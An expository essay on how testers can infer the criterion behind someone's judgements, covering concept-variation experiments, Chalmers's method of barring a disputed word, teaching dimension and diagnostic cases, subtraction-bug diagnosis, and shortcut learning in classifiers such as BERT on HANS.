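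Participants in the first experiment also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They guessed about two thirds whatever the true figure was, except for the answers with the highest agreement, where they guessed higher. Most people thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody had given the same answer. Slips may explain part of this. Someone who clicks on "whale" when she meant "penguin" will probably estimate how many people would choose the penguin. About one answer in eight changed when a question was repeated, so some of the rarest answers may be slips. But slips can't easily explain why people also overestimated agreement when opinion was more evenly divided.

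Murthy and colleagues found that people predicted agreement about colours well. The correlation between expected and actual agreement was 0.88 across words, compared with a rank correlation of 0.45 in Marti and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible, because people may know that others are more likely to share their colour for "lemon" than for "fairness" and still expect too much agreement about both. Murthy and colleagues asked for expectations on a sliding scale with verbal labels, so their correlation mainly shows that people ranked the words well. People may also find it easier to recognise that their colour for "fairness" is personal than that others would compare a finch with other animals differently.

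### Do different answers mean different concepts?

The experiments by Marti and colleagues give good evidence that people's answers form different patterns, each fairly stable within a session, but it is much less clear that the patterns correspond to different concepts. None of the questions was about which birds are finches. Dana and Eli could classify the same birds as finches all their lives and still fall into different groups, because Dana compares animals by size and Eli by ancestry. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements depend on the respects in which people compare things, but argue that different judgements still indicate some underlying difference. Dana and Eli do differ, but in how they understand "similar".

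The feature questions may measure beliefs. Participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether they are graceful. Someone who has only seen seals lying on rocks might say no, then change her answer after watching one swim. She would still count the same animals as seals, so on many accounts she would have changed her conception of seals but kept the same concept. The researchers add that people may mean different things by an adjective such as "interesting".

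The objection is stronger for politicians. Participants agreed that Donald Trump was rich and not humble, but divided over whether he was interesting. Two voters could disagree about all 105 adjectives and still be talking about the same man. Marti and colleagues suggest that differences in meaning help to explain why people talk past each other in politics. But if one voter says that a politician is honest and another denies it, they may understand each other and disagree. The method found more variants for politicians than for animals, as we would expect if it picked up differences of opinion.

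A defender of the study can reply that this relies on a philosopher's notion of a concept. According to *Generics and Concepts*, philosophers usually treat a concept as something that two people can both grasp, whereas psychologists tend to assume that what they study in people's behaviour is the concept itself. If Dana's concept of a seal is the information she uses when she thinks about seals, then someone with a different belief about how graceful seals are has a different concept, or at least a different variant of it. Marti and colleagues point out that, on several theories, the meaning of a word depends on the features people associate with it.

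One problem with that reply is that there may be no fixed number of concepts of a finch to discover. The researchers say that their figures probably underestimate the number of variants, because more questions would reveal more differences. But if enough questions would separate almost any two people, the number of variants depends on how many questions a tester asks. People may also vary smoothly, for example in how much weight they give to size, and a model that looks for groups would still divide them into groups.

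Marti and colleagues also repeated their questions within a single session. Over a month, most of Verheyen and colleagues' students changed groups for at least one category, and Marti and colleagues' participants might have done the same. The groups may therefore reflect how people approached a task on one day.

In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues used cartoon faces to try to separate unclear cases from differences between concepts. They had 253 people adjust the faces in chains, where one person moved a slider to change a single feature, such as the mouth or the eyebrows, and passed the face to the next. In some chains the goal was the happiest possible face, in some the saddest, and in some a face that left people unsure whether it was happy. Another 684 people then rated the resulting faces for happiness, sadness and four other emotions.

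People disagreed more about the ambiguous faces when judging whether a face was positive or negative overall, but their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for faces from the happy chains. Liu and colleagues infer that people differ in their concepts of happiness as well as in how they handle unclear cases. They adjusted for some people using more of the slider than others, and ratings of how sad the happy faces were varied less, so general unsteadiness with the slider is a poor explanation.

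Their inference still goes further than the ratings require. Two people who are both certain that a face is happy can disagree about how happy it is, perhaps because they share a criterion for happiness but have different ideas of what an extremely happy face looks like. The study also reports no repeated ratings of a face by the same person, so we can't tell how much of the variation is stable. It is still a useful warning that people who agree on whether a word applies may disagree about how well it applies.

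### Two groups of people, or two criteria in each person?

Stable differences within a population may also be misleading if each person uses more than one criterion. This possibility has mattered in experiments on reference. According to descriptive theories, a name or general term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. According to causal theories, it refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of communication Kripke described.

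Kripke used an invented story about the logician Kurt Gödel to contrast the theories. Suppose that a speaker knows Gödel only as the man who proved a famous theorem, but that someone else proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. A descriptive theory implies that the speaker's word "Gödel" refers to the unknown author, while a causal theory implies that it refers to the thief. When Edouard Machery and colleagues presented a story like this, about two thirds of American participants and one third of Chinese participants gave the causal answer. These results do not necessarily mean that each population contains one group that follows the descriptive theory and another that follows the causal theory.

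Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, tested that conclusion for concepts of both natural kinds, such as a species or a metal, and nominal kinds, whose members have little in common beyond meeting a definition. A tester can't tell from group percentages whether people fall into two camps, so the tester has to look at several answers from each person. In a ten-case test, two pure camps would produce only scores of ten and zero, whereas many scores would fall in between if each person mixed the two ways of answering.

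Across two experiments, Genone and Lombrozo found that both descriptive and causal information affected people's judgements, with no reliable difference between natural and nominal kinds. The same individuals relied on both types of information. Genone and Lombrozo therefore suggest a hybrid theory, in which both factors help to determine reference, and reject the explanation that some people are pure descriptive theorists and others pure causal theorists. If they are right, two people who disagree about a case may be weighing the same two considerations differently.

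Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue instead, in *Ambiguous Reference*, that a natural kind term has a causal reading in some conversations and a descriptive reading in others. A person who gives both kinds of answer would then have two criteria and switch between them, rather than one criterion that combines them. A tester should be able to distinguish the two proposals by keeping the facts of a story the same and changing the conversation around it. If people's answers shifted, that would favour ambiguity, though a defender of the hybrid theory could say that the conversation had changed the weights within the combined criterion.

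*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) questions whether such contradictory answers reveal anyone's criterion. In its experiments, as in some earlier ones, participants contradicted each other and themselves. The paper attributes this to a lack of competence with the terms, because the experiments used words that participants had never met, fantastical stories, or both. This is a reasonable objection to asking about an invented species, but it can't explain all inconsistency, since McCloskey and Glucksberg's students knew the word "furniture" well and still changed their minds about bookends. According to the paper, some terms are probably descriptive, some causal, some ambiguous and some hybrid.

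### Barring the contested word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a method that Dana and Eli could use to find out what their own disagreement is about, which they can't learn from statistics on groups of people. In a verbal dispute, as Chalmers describes it in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the parties seem to disagree about the world only because they disagree about what some word means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and some onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once the onlookers separate these two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

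In Chalmers's method of elimination, the parties try to restate their disagreement without the contested word. If they can find a sentence that they still disagree about, and that disagreement is part of the original one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can find no such sentence, the dispute was probably wholly verbal.

Suppose Dana says a tomato is a vegetable and Eli says it isn't. They agree not to use the word "vegetable", or "fruit", which would raise the same question. They can still ask whether a tomato develops from a flower, whether it contains seeds, and whether most people would serve it with the main course or dessert. If they agree about all of this, their dispute was about the word. Dana was probably going by cooking and Eli by botany. But if Eli thinks tomatoes grow underground like potatoes, they will still disagree without using either word, and looking at a tomato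 plant should settle it.

The same method could improve the experiments on similarity. A tester could bar the word "similar" and ask which of two animals is closer to a finch in size, and which is more closely related to it. If people from different groups then gave the same answers, the groups would differ in how they compare animals. If they still disagreed, at least some of the difference would be in their beliefs.

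However, a verbal dispute does not show that the parties have different concepts. In one of Chalmers's examples, two people agree that Sue said something false that she did not believe to be false. One of them says that she lied, but withdraws the claim when he reflects that a lie is more than a false statement. Chalmers allows that both had the same concept of lying throughout, but he still counts the dispute as verbal, because they agreed about everything that Sue did. He treats disputes between people who defer to their community's use of a word in the same way. Dana and Eli might both defer to other English speakers about "vegetable", as Burge's patient defers to his doctor about "arthritis", and one of them might be mistaken about how others use the word.

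The method also doesn't distinguish people who use different criteria from people who apply the same criterion with different thresholds. Two people may agree that someone is 180 centimetres tall and disagree about whether he is tall. Without the word "tall", they have nothing left to dispute, even if both go by height and their thresholds differ only slightly. The method is best at distinguishing disagreements about the facts from other disagreements.

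Barring a disputed word also works only if both parties understand the replacement words in the same way. Eli might say that a vegetable is any edible part of a plant other than its seed-bearing part, and Dana might then question what counts as edible. They can bar that word too, but they will eventually run out of useful replacements. Chalmers thinks some concepts are so basic that we cannot restate a dispute about them in simpler terms. Words such as "ought" may express such concepts. If two people agree about all the consequences of an action but disagree about whether they ought to do it, the lack of another way to put the question doesn't show that they disagree only about a word.

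A critic can also question whether a difference in meaning explains a disagreement about cases. Chalmers's definition works best if people disagree about cases because of beliefs, perhaps unspoken, about what their words mean. But Dana may have no view about the meaning of "vegetable" beyond her inclination to include tomatoes. An observer would then say that she means something different from Eli because of her verdict, rather than explain her verdict by a difference in meaning. Chalmers leaves this objection open. He suggests we can still say, as an approximation, that such a dispute would disappear if the parties agreed about the meaning.

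Some disputes about words are worth having. Chalmers gives the examples of laws, contracts and promises, where people may need to settle what a word covers to know what they owe. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court decided that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning rather than its botanical one. The judges could have described a tomato fully without using "vegetable", but they would still have had to decide whether the tax applied to it.

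## Which test cases can tell rival criteria apart?

Dana and Eli discovered that she goes by cooking and he goes by botany because the two criteria give different answers for a tomato. They would not have discovered this by arguing about carrots, which are vegetables on either criterion. A tester who can choose the questions can look for cases like the tomato, but only after deciding which criteria to consider.

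The candidate set is the set of criteria that a tester considers possible before testing. A diagnostic case is one on which at least two of these criteria give different verdicts. After each answer, the tester can cross out every criterion that would have given a different answer, assuming that the answer was not a slip. When only one criterion is left, the tester has identified the criterion relative to the candidate set.

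### The restaurant again

Suppose a tester describes each visit to the restaurant only by whether there was a dog and whether an animal disturbed the customers. That gives four kinds of visit, those made by Joe, Derek, Bill and Steve. A criterion assigns a verdict of yes or no to each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible criteria, including odd ones such as condemning people only when there was no dog and no disturbance. Condemning Joe and letting Steve off fixes two of the four verdicts, which leaves four criteria consistent with those judgements.

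| Criterion | Did Derek (quiet guide dog) break the rule? | Did Bill (naughty monkey) break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Text: a dog was present | Yes | No |
| Purpose: an animal disturbed people | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |
| Either | Yes | Yes |

No two rows are alike, so the guide dog and the monkey together separate all four criteria. Either visit alone would only divide them into two pairs. Derek's visit, for example, separates Ana, who goes by the text, from Ben, who goes by the purpose, but not from someone who condemns a visit on either ground.

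Chen condemned only Joe, so the tester writes down "both". But suppose Chen actually follows the text with an exception for assistance animals. He would condemn Joe, whose dog is a pet. He would excuse Derek because of the exception, and Bill and Steve because they brought no dog. These are the same four verdicts that "both" gives. To separate the two criteria, the tester needs a new case, such as a quiet pet dog. Chen will condemn its owner if he makes an exception only for assistance animals, and excuse the owner if he requires a disturbance as well as a dog. (An unruly guide dog would also work, with the verdicts reversed.)

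The tester missed this possibility by treating Derek's animal only as a dog that disturbs nobody. Adding a third feature, whether the animal is an assistance animal, gives eight kinds of visit and 2⁸ = 256 possible criteria. Somebody could then propose a fourth feature, such as whether the customer had telephoned in advance. The tester could not have told from Chen's answers that a criterion was missing, because "both" fitted them perfectly. A test can therefore identify a criterion only relative to a set of candidates and a way of describing the cases.

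### How many cases are enough?

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, give a measure of how many cases it takes to single out a criterion. They imagine a teacher who knows the right criterion and shows a learner some cases with their correct verdicts. A teaching sequence for a criterion c is a list of such labelled cases that fits c and no other member of the candidate set C. The teaching dimension of C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever criterion is hardest to single out:

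TD(C) = the maximum, over every c in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c

Goldman and Kearns call the members of C "concepts", but they define a concept as a function from cases to yes or no, so two criteria that agree on every case count as the same concept.

The teaching dimension of the sixteen restaurant criteria is 4, because changing any single verdict turns one of them into another. For the four criteria in the table it is 2, and if the tester considers only text and purpose it is 1. If the tester considers text, purpose and "both", the number of verdicts needed depends on the criterion. "Derek broke the rule" is enough to single out the text, and "Bill broke the rule" the purpose. Singling out "both" takes two verdicts, because excusing Derek excludes only the text and excusing Bill excludes only the purpose.

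A set of three candidates can have a teaching dimension of at most two. The maximum for any set is the number of candidates minus one, because at worst each rival needs its own case to exclude it. Larger sets can also reach their maximum. An example is the rule "no dogs" together with a hundred variants that each exempt a different breed. One exempt spaniel is enough to single out the spaniel variant, but to single out the plain rule, the teacher has to show that it covers all hundred breeds. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a set reaches its maximum, removing one particular candidate, in this example the plain rule, reduces the teaching dimension to 1.

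If the candidate set includes every quus-like variant of addition, no finite list of correct answers can exclude them all, so addition is in the same position as the plain rule.

A tester has a harder job than a teacher because she doesn't know the criterion in advance. Goldman and Kearns observe that a tester who wants to be certain of identifying any criterion in the set must sometimes ask at least as many questions as the teaching dimension, because a shorter list of answers would itself be a shorter teaching sequence. She may need many more. If she knows that a customer excuses exactly one of the hundred breeds, a teacher could show her which one with a single case, but on her own she might have to ask about ninety-nine.

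Assumptions about the form of the criterion can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose that visits vary in ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 kinds of visit. If any pattern of verdicts is possible, the tester has to ask about all 1,024. If she assumes instead that a visit breaks the rule exactly when certain features are all present, as with "both", there are still 1,024 possible criteria, one for each selection of features. But she only has to ask about ten visits, each lacking a different feature. A visit with all ten features must break the rule, so if removing one changes the verdict, that feature belongs to the criterion. A teacher could single out "both" with only three cases: a disturbing dog with the other eight features absent, a dog that disturbs nobody, and a disturbance without a dog.

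These savings are reliable only if the assumption holds. Someone who condemns a visit for either the dog or the disturbance does not use a criterion of this form. If a visit has all ten features, removing just one of these two leaves the other, so the verdict never changes. The tester would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters to that person.

Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest possible test is equivalent to a well-known problem called minimum set cover. Each case "covers" the rivals it would exclude, and the aim is to cover all the rivals with as few cases as possible. No known method does this quickly for every large set. A simple approach is to repeatedly choose the case that excludes the most remaining rivals. The resulting list is longer than the shortest one by no more than a logarithmic factor.

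### Slips and repeated questions

These results assume that people never misapply their own criterion. If Ana applies hers correctly nine times in ten, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one of her verdicts on Derek and Bill is a mistake. The tester would then assign Ana the wrong criterion without noticing, because every possible pair of verdicts matches one of the four criteria in the table.

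Treating an answer as evidence for a criterion is therefore safer than permanently ruling out its rivals. Suppose the tester asks Chen about a quiet pet dog, and he says that its owner broke the rule. If he slips in 10% of his answers, the chance of this answer is 0.9 if he follows the text with an exception for assistance animals and 0.1 if he follows "both", so the answer favours the exception by 9 to 1. When slips are independent, the tester can multiply these ratios, so three agreeing answers favour the exception by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. If two answers favour the exception and one favours "both", the overall ratio is 9 to 1 for the exception.

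The tester has to combine these ratios with how plausible she found each criterion at the start. If she first thought "both" was nine times as likely as the exception, three answers that favour the exception leave the odds at 81 to 1 for the exception. The ratios also compare only the two criteria she had in mind, and a third might predict the same answers just as well.

A slip rate of 10% is plausible. If slips were independent and occurred at that rate, people would change about 18% of their yes-or-no answers when asked again (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The students Verheyen and colleagues tested changed about 16% over a month, although some of those changes may have reflected a new criterion.

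When the tester questions a language model, repeated answers to the same prompt may not be independent evidence. If she asks the quiet-dog question three times, all three answers come from probabilities that the model computed from the same words. An incidental detail, perhaps the dog's name or a resemblance to a story in the training text, may push those probabilities towards the wrong verdict every time. Suppose that one prompt in ten contains a detail that reverses all the model's answers to it, and that there are no other errors. Three agreeing answers to one prompt, or even 240, then favour a criterion by only 9 to 1, the same as a single answer.

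Repeating a prompt measures how often the model gives each verdict on it, which is useful if the answers vary. To learn about the criterion, the tester should ask about different cases, worded differently, that separate the same two candidates, such as a sleeping spaniel, a silent poodle under a table and a greyhound that nobody noticed. The model's errors on these cases are less likely to coincide, though they still could if, for instance, it reacts to the word "pet" in all of them. Different cases also bring in different background beliefs. For example, a person or a model may suspect that a spaniel is more likely to bark than a greyhound.

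### Criteria that weigh several cues

Some people use a criterion that a tester can't write as a short combination of yes-or-no features. Suppose a customer called Fay adds up weighted scores for an animal's loudness and size, and condemns a visit if the total is high enough. The tester can present many visits, record the loudness, size and verdict for each, and have a computer find the weights that best predict the verdicts. This is a regression on verdicts. With yes-or-no answers, the usual version predicts the chance of a "yes", which rises with the total.

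If every loud animal in the sample is also large, and to the same degree, regression can't tell which cue matters to Fay. She could ignore either one and give the same verdicts. A weaker correlation causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the two cues have a correlation of 0.5, each is on a standard scale with a bell-shaped distribution, and people condemn half of the visits. Someone who gives loudness three times the weight of size will then disagree with someone who weights them equally on only about 9% of visits. Weights of three to one and two to one lead to different verdicts on only about 3%. If Fay slips in 10% of her answers, her slips will outnumber the visits in that 3% by more than three to one.

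When cues tend to rise and fall together, an animal that scores highly under one set of weights usually scores highly under another, so quite different weights can predict verdicts almost equally well. Equal weights may be accurate enough for a restaurant owner who only wants to predict whether Fay will complain, but a tester who wants to know Fay's criterion should be cautious about inferring it from the best-fitting weights.

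The tester can reduce this problem by choosing visits in which the cues conflict, such as those with quiet Great Danes and yapping chihuahuas. If the correlation between loudness and size is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the people with weights of three to one and one to one will disagree about 23% of visits instead of 9%. Even then, regression can only weight cues that the tester has recorded. If Fay actually goes by smell, and large dogs smell more, the regression will wrongly give weight to size.

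### Experiments that make rival models disagree

When the rival criteria are computer programs, a tester can search for cases on which they disagree. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that automates this search. Language models write theories of human choice as programs. In each cycle, the system designs an experiment for which two theories make different predictions, collects answers, and revises or replaces the theory that did worse.

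Participants chose between two products using ratings from experts who differed in reliability. Psychologists have proposed several strategies for such choices. In take-the-best, a person follows the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other, and ignores the rest. In tallying, she counts the favourable ratings for each product. In a weighted sum, she gives more weight to the ratings of more reliable experts. To see how an experiment could separate these strategies, suppose five experts have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.55, and each recommends one of the two products.

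| Strategy | A has the best expert, B has the other four | A has the two best experts, B has the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A | A |
| Weighted sum | B | A |
| Tallying | B | B |

Here the two questions separate the three strategies, and one pattern of answers, A and then B, fits none of them. If someone gives that pattern, the tester knows that the person has made a slip or that the tester's list of strategies is incomplete. In the restaurant test, every pattern of answers fitted at least one strategy.

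Cases designed to separate two rival theories can show that both are wrong. Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated answers, where they knew the correct strategy. In one example, a weighted sum generated the answers, but AutoCog started with take-the-best and tallying as its two theories. On the cases where these disagreed, the answers fell between the two predictions, closer to tallying. AutoCog inferred that both the number of experts and their reliability mattered, and it replaced take-the-best with a weighted sum.

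That result alone might reflect what the language models had already read, because the standard strategies are well known. The researchers therefore also simulated unconventional strategies. AutoCog recovered some of these within five cycles, including one that alternated between options. For two others, one that followed a single cue and one that went against the majority, it needed more cycles, up to twenty, to find theories that produced similar choices. Its performance worsened when the researchers replaced three quarters of the answers with coin flips.

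With 250 human participants and ten experiments, the system reduced its best theory's prediction error by about 90% over five cycles. It ended with two theories. In the first, each person uses a weighted sum but raises the experts' reliabilities to a power that differs from person to person. A power of 0 gives every expert the same weight, which is tallying. A power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a high power approaches take-the-best. In the example above, a power of 10 gives the best expert a weight of 0.35 and the other four a combined weight of 0.11. In the second theory, each person switches at random between take-the-best and a weighted sum.

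The two theories could predict similar totals for a group but different patterns of choices for individuals. If Fay always uses the same power, she should usually make the same choice across pairs that set the best expert against the other four, whereas her choices should vary if she switches strategies. A tester therefore needs many answers from each person to decide between the theories, as in the dispute about what names refer to.

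### Diagnosing faulty arithmetic

Researchers had an early chance to use this method on a large scale in arithmetic. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted a system that would explain a pupil's mistakes as well as detect them. They and their colleagues treated a pupil's answers as the output of a procedure, often the correct one with a slight alteration, which they called a bug.

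A pupil who follows a faulty procedure, or bug, can look careless. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. When the digits in a column added up to ten or more, he often wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the other digit. On a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the final answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems too. The boy did some simple sums correctly, such as 17 + 8, perhaps by counting on his fingers, so even this diagnosis had to include two procedures and some idea of when he used each.

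Most of the later work concerned subtraction. A constructed example shows why the choice of problems matters. One faulty procedure is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another is to borrow ten when necessary but forget to reduce the next column.

| Procedure | 57 − 12 | 52 − 17 | 52 − 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 45 | 45 | 46 |
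| Borrows without reducing the next column | 45 | 45 | 44 |

All three procedures give the right answer to 57 − 12. A wrong answer to the next problem reveals an error but not which procedure produced it, because 7 − 2 and 12 − 7 both equal 5. The three procedures give different answers to the last problem, so a single answer is enough to tell them apart. A yes-or-no verdict could not do this, because it can only divide the candidates into two groups.

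In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) set a strict standard for saying that a pupil has a bug. The bug must predict the actual digits of the pupil's wrong answers, not just which problems the pupil will get wrong, and it must account for a whole test. They argue that this leaves little chance of mistaking random errors for a bug, though they accept that pupils also make slips. By then, their group's diagnostic programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, had analysed the work of thousands of pupils, and new bugs were becoming rare.

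The programs accounted for a pupil's errors by combining bugs from a list specified in advance, as Brown and VanLehn explain elsewhere, so they could find only the bugs on that list. VanLehn (1987), in *Student Modelling*, reports that researchers compiled DEBUGGY's library of 104 subtraction bugs by examining several thousand tests by hand. If a pupil has a bug that is missing from such a library, he warns, the program will try to fit the answers with a combination of other bugs and may misdiagnose the pupil completely. The same thing happened to Chen when the tester's list left out the exception for assistance animals.

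Some evidence suggests that omissions from the library mattered in practice. A theory of how pupils improvise when they get stuck predicted further bugs. When researchers added these to the library and reanalysed the tests, the new bugs fitted some pupils' answers much better. Orey and Burton (1992) later wrote in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs of this type had been unable to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. (This was John Burton, not Brown's co-author Richard Burton.) That figure alone doesn't show whether those children had unlisted bugs, changed procedures during the test or made many slips.

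Building bugs from smaller parts can enlarge the candidate set. VanLehn describes a program that combined an action, such as adding ten to the top digit, with any selection of conditions for performing it. With A actions and P conditions, it could represent about A × 2ᴾ bugs, so five actions and ten conditions would give over 5,000. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) took a related approach because lists written by hand do not extend to new procedures or unforeseen misconceptions. Its system infers from a pupil's answers how the pupil has wrongly combined basic skills. A larger set is less likely to omit the procedure the pupil is using, but it usually contains more rivals that fit the same answers, so the tester needs more diagnostic problems.

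### Inferring rules from wrong answers

Language models can now propose candidates that nobody has listed. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to ARC, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The study used wrong answers from nearly 1,400 people and from two language models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. These two models made many errors, although the strongest models now solve nearly all of the puzzles.

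For each wrong answer, the researchers gave another language model a program for the correct rule and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran the altered program and kept it only if its output matched, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. This procedure accounted for 49% of the human errors, excluding near misses and copied grids, and for 51% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model and its level of effort.

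In one puzzle, solvers had to colour the least common shape red and every other shape blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third, so the third example distinguishes it from the correct rule. Some participants had apparently not checked their rule against the third example, or had kept the rule despite it. Of the human errors for which the method found programs, about 21% matched rules that fitted some of the examples but not all.

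The inferred rules were also simpler than the correct ones. On the half of the puzzles for which people had written correct programs, the programs inferred from human errors were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The editing procedure tends to shorten programs anyway, but when the researchers used it to reproduce correct answers, the programs were only 5% shorter, so the procedure alone is unlikely to have caused the difference. However, because edits could replace lines and not add them, the method was likely to miss people who used a more complicated rule than the correct one.

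It is harder to say that a particular person used a particular program. Two different programs could produce the median wrong answer. For example, a square whose centre keeps its old colour could come from a rule that recolours only the background cells, or from a rule that is missing its last step, filling in the centre. To check the method, LeGris and colleagues altered some correct programs and tried to recover the alterations from the output. With up to three edits, the method found a program that matched the output for 99% of these planted errors, but found the planted program itself only about two thirds of the time.

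The method's check is also weaker than the one Brown and VanLehn required. Their bugs had to predict a pupil's answers to a whole test, whereas here the language model was given one wrong answer and searched for a program to match it. A complete grid contains far more information than a yes or no, so an accidental match is less likely, but the program has not been tested on any of the person's other answers. If two programs match, a tester could search for a grid on which their outputs differ and give it to the same participant. With only the original answer, the tester has to choose between them using assumptions about which rules people are likely to use.

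For about 2% of the human errors that the method could reproduce, it found rules that fitted every example in the puzzle but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. LeGris and colleagues call these rules arguably as valid as the intended ones. The examples did not single out the intended rule, so someone who followed one of the others could not have learned from them that it was wrong.

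## Which criterion does a trained classifier learn when several fit its examples?

The examples used to train a classifier, like those in a grid puzzle, may fit a rule that nobody intended. For instance, if an engineer's restaurant records cover only unruly dogs and visits without animals, the labels fit a rule about dogs and a rule about disturbance equally well.

Training looks for a function f, from cases to labels, with a low average loss on the n examples:

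average loss of f = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the answer gets further from the label. The procedure starts from weights that are at least partly random and changes them in many small steps to reduce the average penalty. A function that responds to dogs and one that responds to disturbance can have equally low average penalties, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Engineers then usually test the result on held-out examples, which they set aside at random before training. These come from the same source as the training examples, so the two criteria will probably agree on them too.

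Inductive bias is a training set-up's tendency to learn some of the functions that fit the examples rather than others. It can come from the network's design, the form of its inputs, or earlier training on other material. For example, a network that receives only black-and-white photographs cannot learn to classify by colour. Where the bias leaves several functions possible, which one the network learns can depend on chance differences in the starting weights or the order of the examples.

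A shortcut is an unintended criterion that works on the training examples and on similar test cases but fails on other cases that matter. Whether "dog" or "disturbance" is the shortcut depends on which one the restaurant owner intended.

### Word overlap and texture

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in programs that judge whether one sentence implies another. The programs had learned from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. One possible shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge".

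In the MNLI training set, 2,158 pairs supported this shortcut and 261 contradicted it. A program that used it would misclassify about 11% of the pairs with complete overlap, but those errors would affect fewer than one in a thousand training pairs. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a program could handle them by learning a second shortcut about "not".

The researchers built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs based on thirty patterns. Overlap, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the patterns and the wrong answer for the rest. They tested four programs, including BERT, a Google language model that they had further trained on MNLI. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four programs almost always answered that the first sentence implied the second, so their scores were nearly perfect where the shortcuts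 work but mostly below 10% where the shortcuts fail. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the low scores reflect a systematic error.

Overlap only approximately describes BERT's criterion. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", but 49% on pairs like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned". A program that used only overlap would have scored 0% on both kinds. The 95 online participants who tried some of the pairs were right 76% of the time. They did about equally well whether or not the shortcuts worked, so their mistakes probably had another cause.

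The four programs had learned from the same MNLI pairs, so some of the differences between them reflect inductive bias. One ignores word order, so it could not have learned to distinguish a sentence from its reverse, whatever the examples showed. Another receives each sentence's grammatical structure along with its words, and did better than the rest on one group of patterns where structure matters.

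More training examples can rule out one shortcut, but a program may then learn another. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built on the HANS patterns to the training set, the programs did very well on new pairs of the same kinds, except for the one that ignores word order. When the researchers left some patterns out of the added pairs, BERT handled several of the omitted patterns correctly, but it rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence. The added pairs still included many passive sentences followed by an invalid inference, so BERT had probably learned to reject inferences from passive sentences.

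Classifiers of photographs can also use an unintended criterion. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with pictures of objects and textures that all four networks in the study could label correctly, so a network that ignored the cat's shape had at least recognised the original cat. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of sixteen categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. (Many of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike, and these figures leave out answers that matched neither cue.)

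The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that a classifier can sort fairly well without using overall shape. A network that could only examine patches nine pixels square included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues gave each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested a network with this kind of restriction on the altered photographs, it managed only 10%. ResNet-50, a standard network without the restriction, chose shape in 22% of the conflicts between shape and texture after training on ordinary ImageNet, and in 81% after training on the altered photographs. Its design therefore allowed it to learn either criterion, depending on the training examples.

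### Equal scores, different criteria

Two training runs with the same design and the same examples can produce different criteria. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI a hundred times, starting from the same pre-trained model each time. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final component that turns BERT's output into a label.

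All hundred networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and on average two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of its pairs. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The researchers suggest that many settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, and that a network with a weak inductive bias may end up at any of them. They think a stronger bias might be needed for more consistent results.

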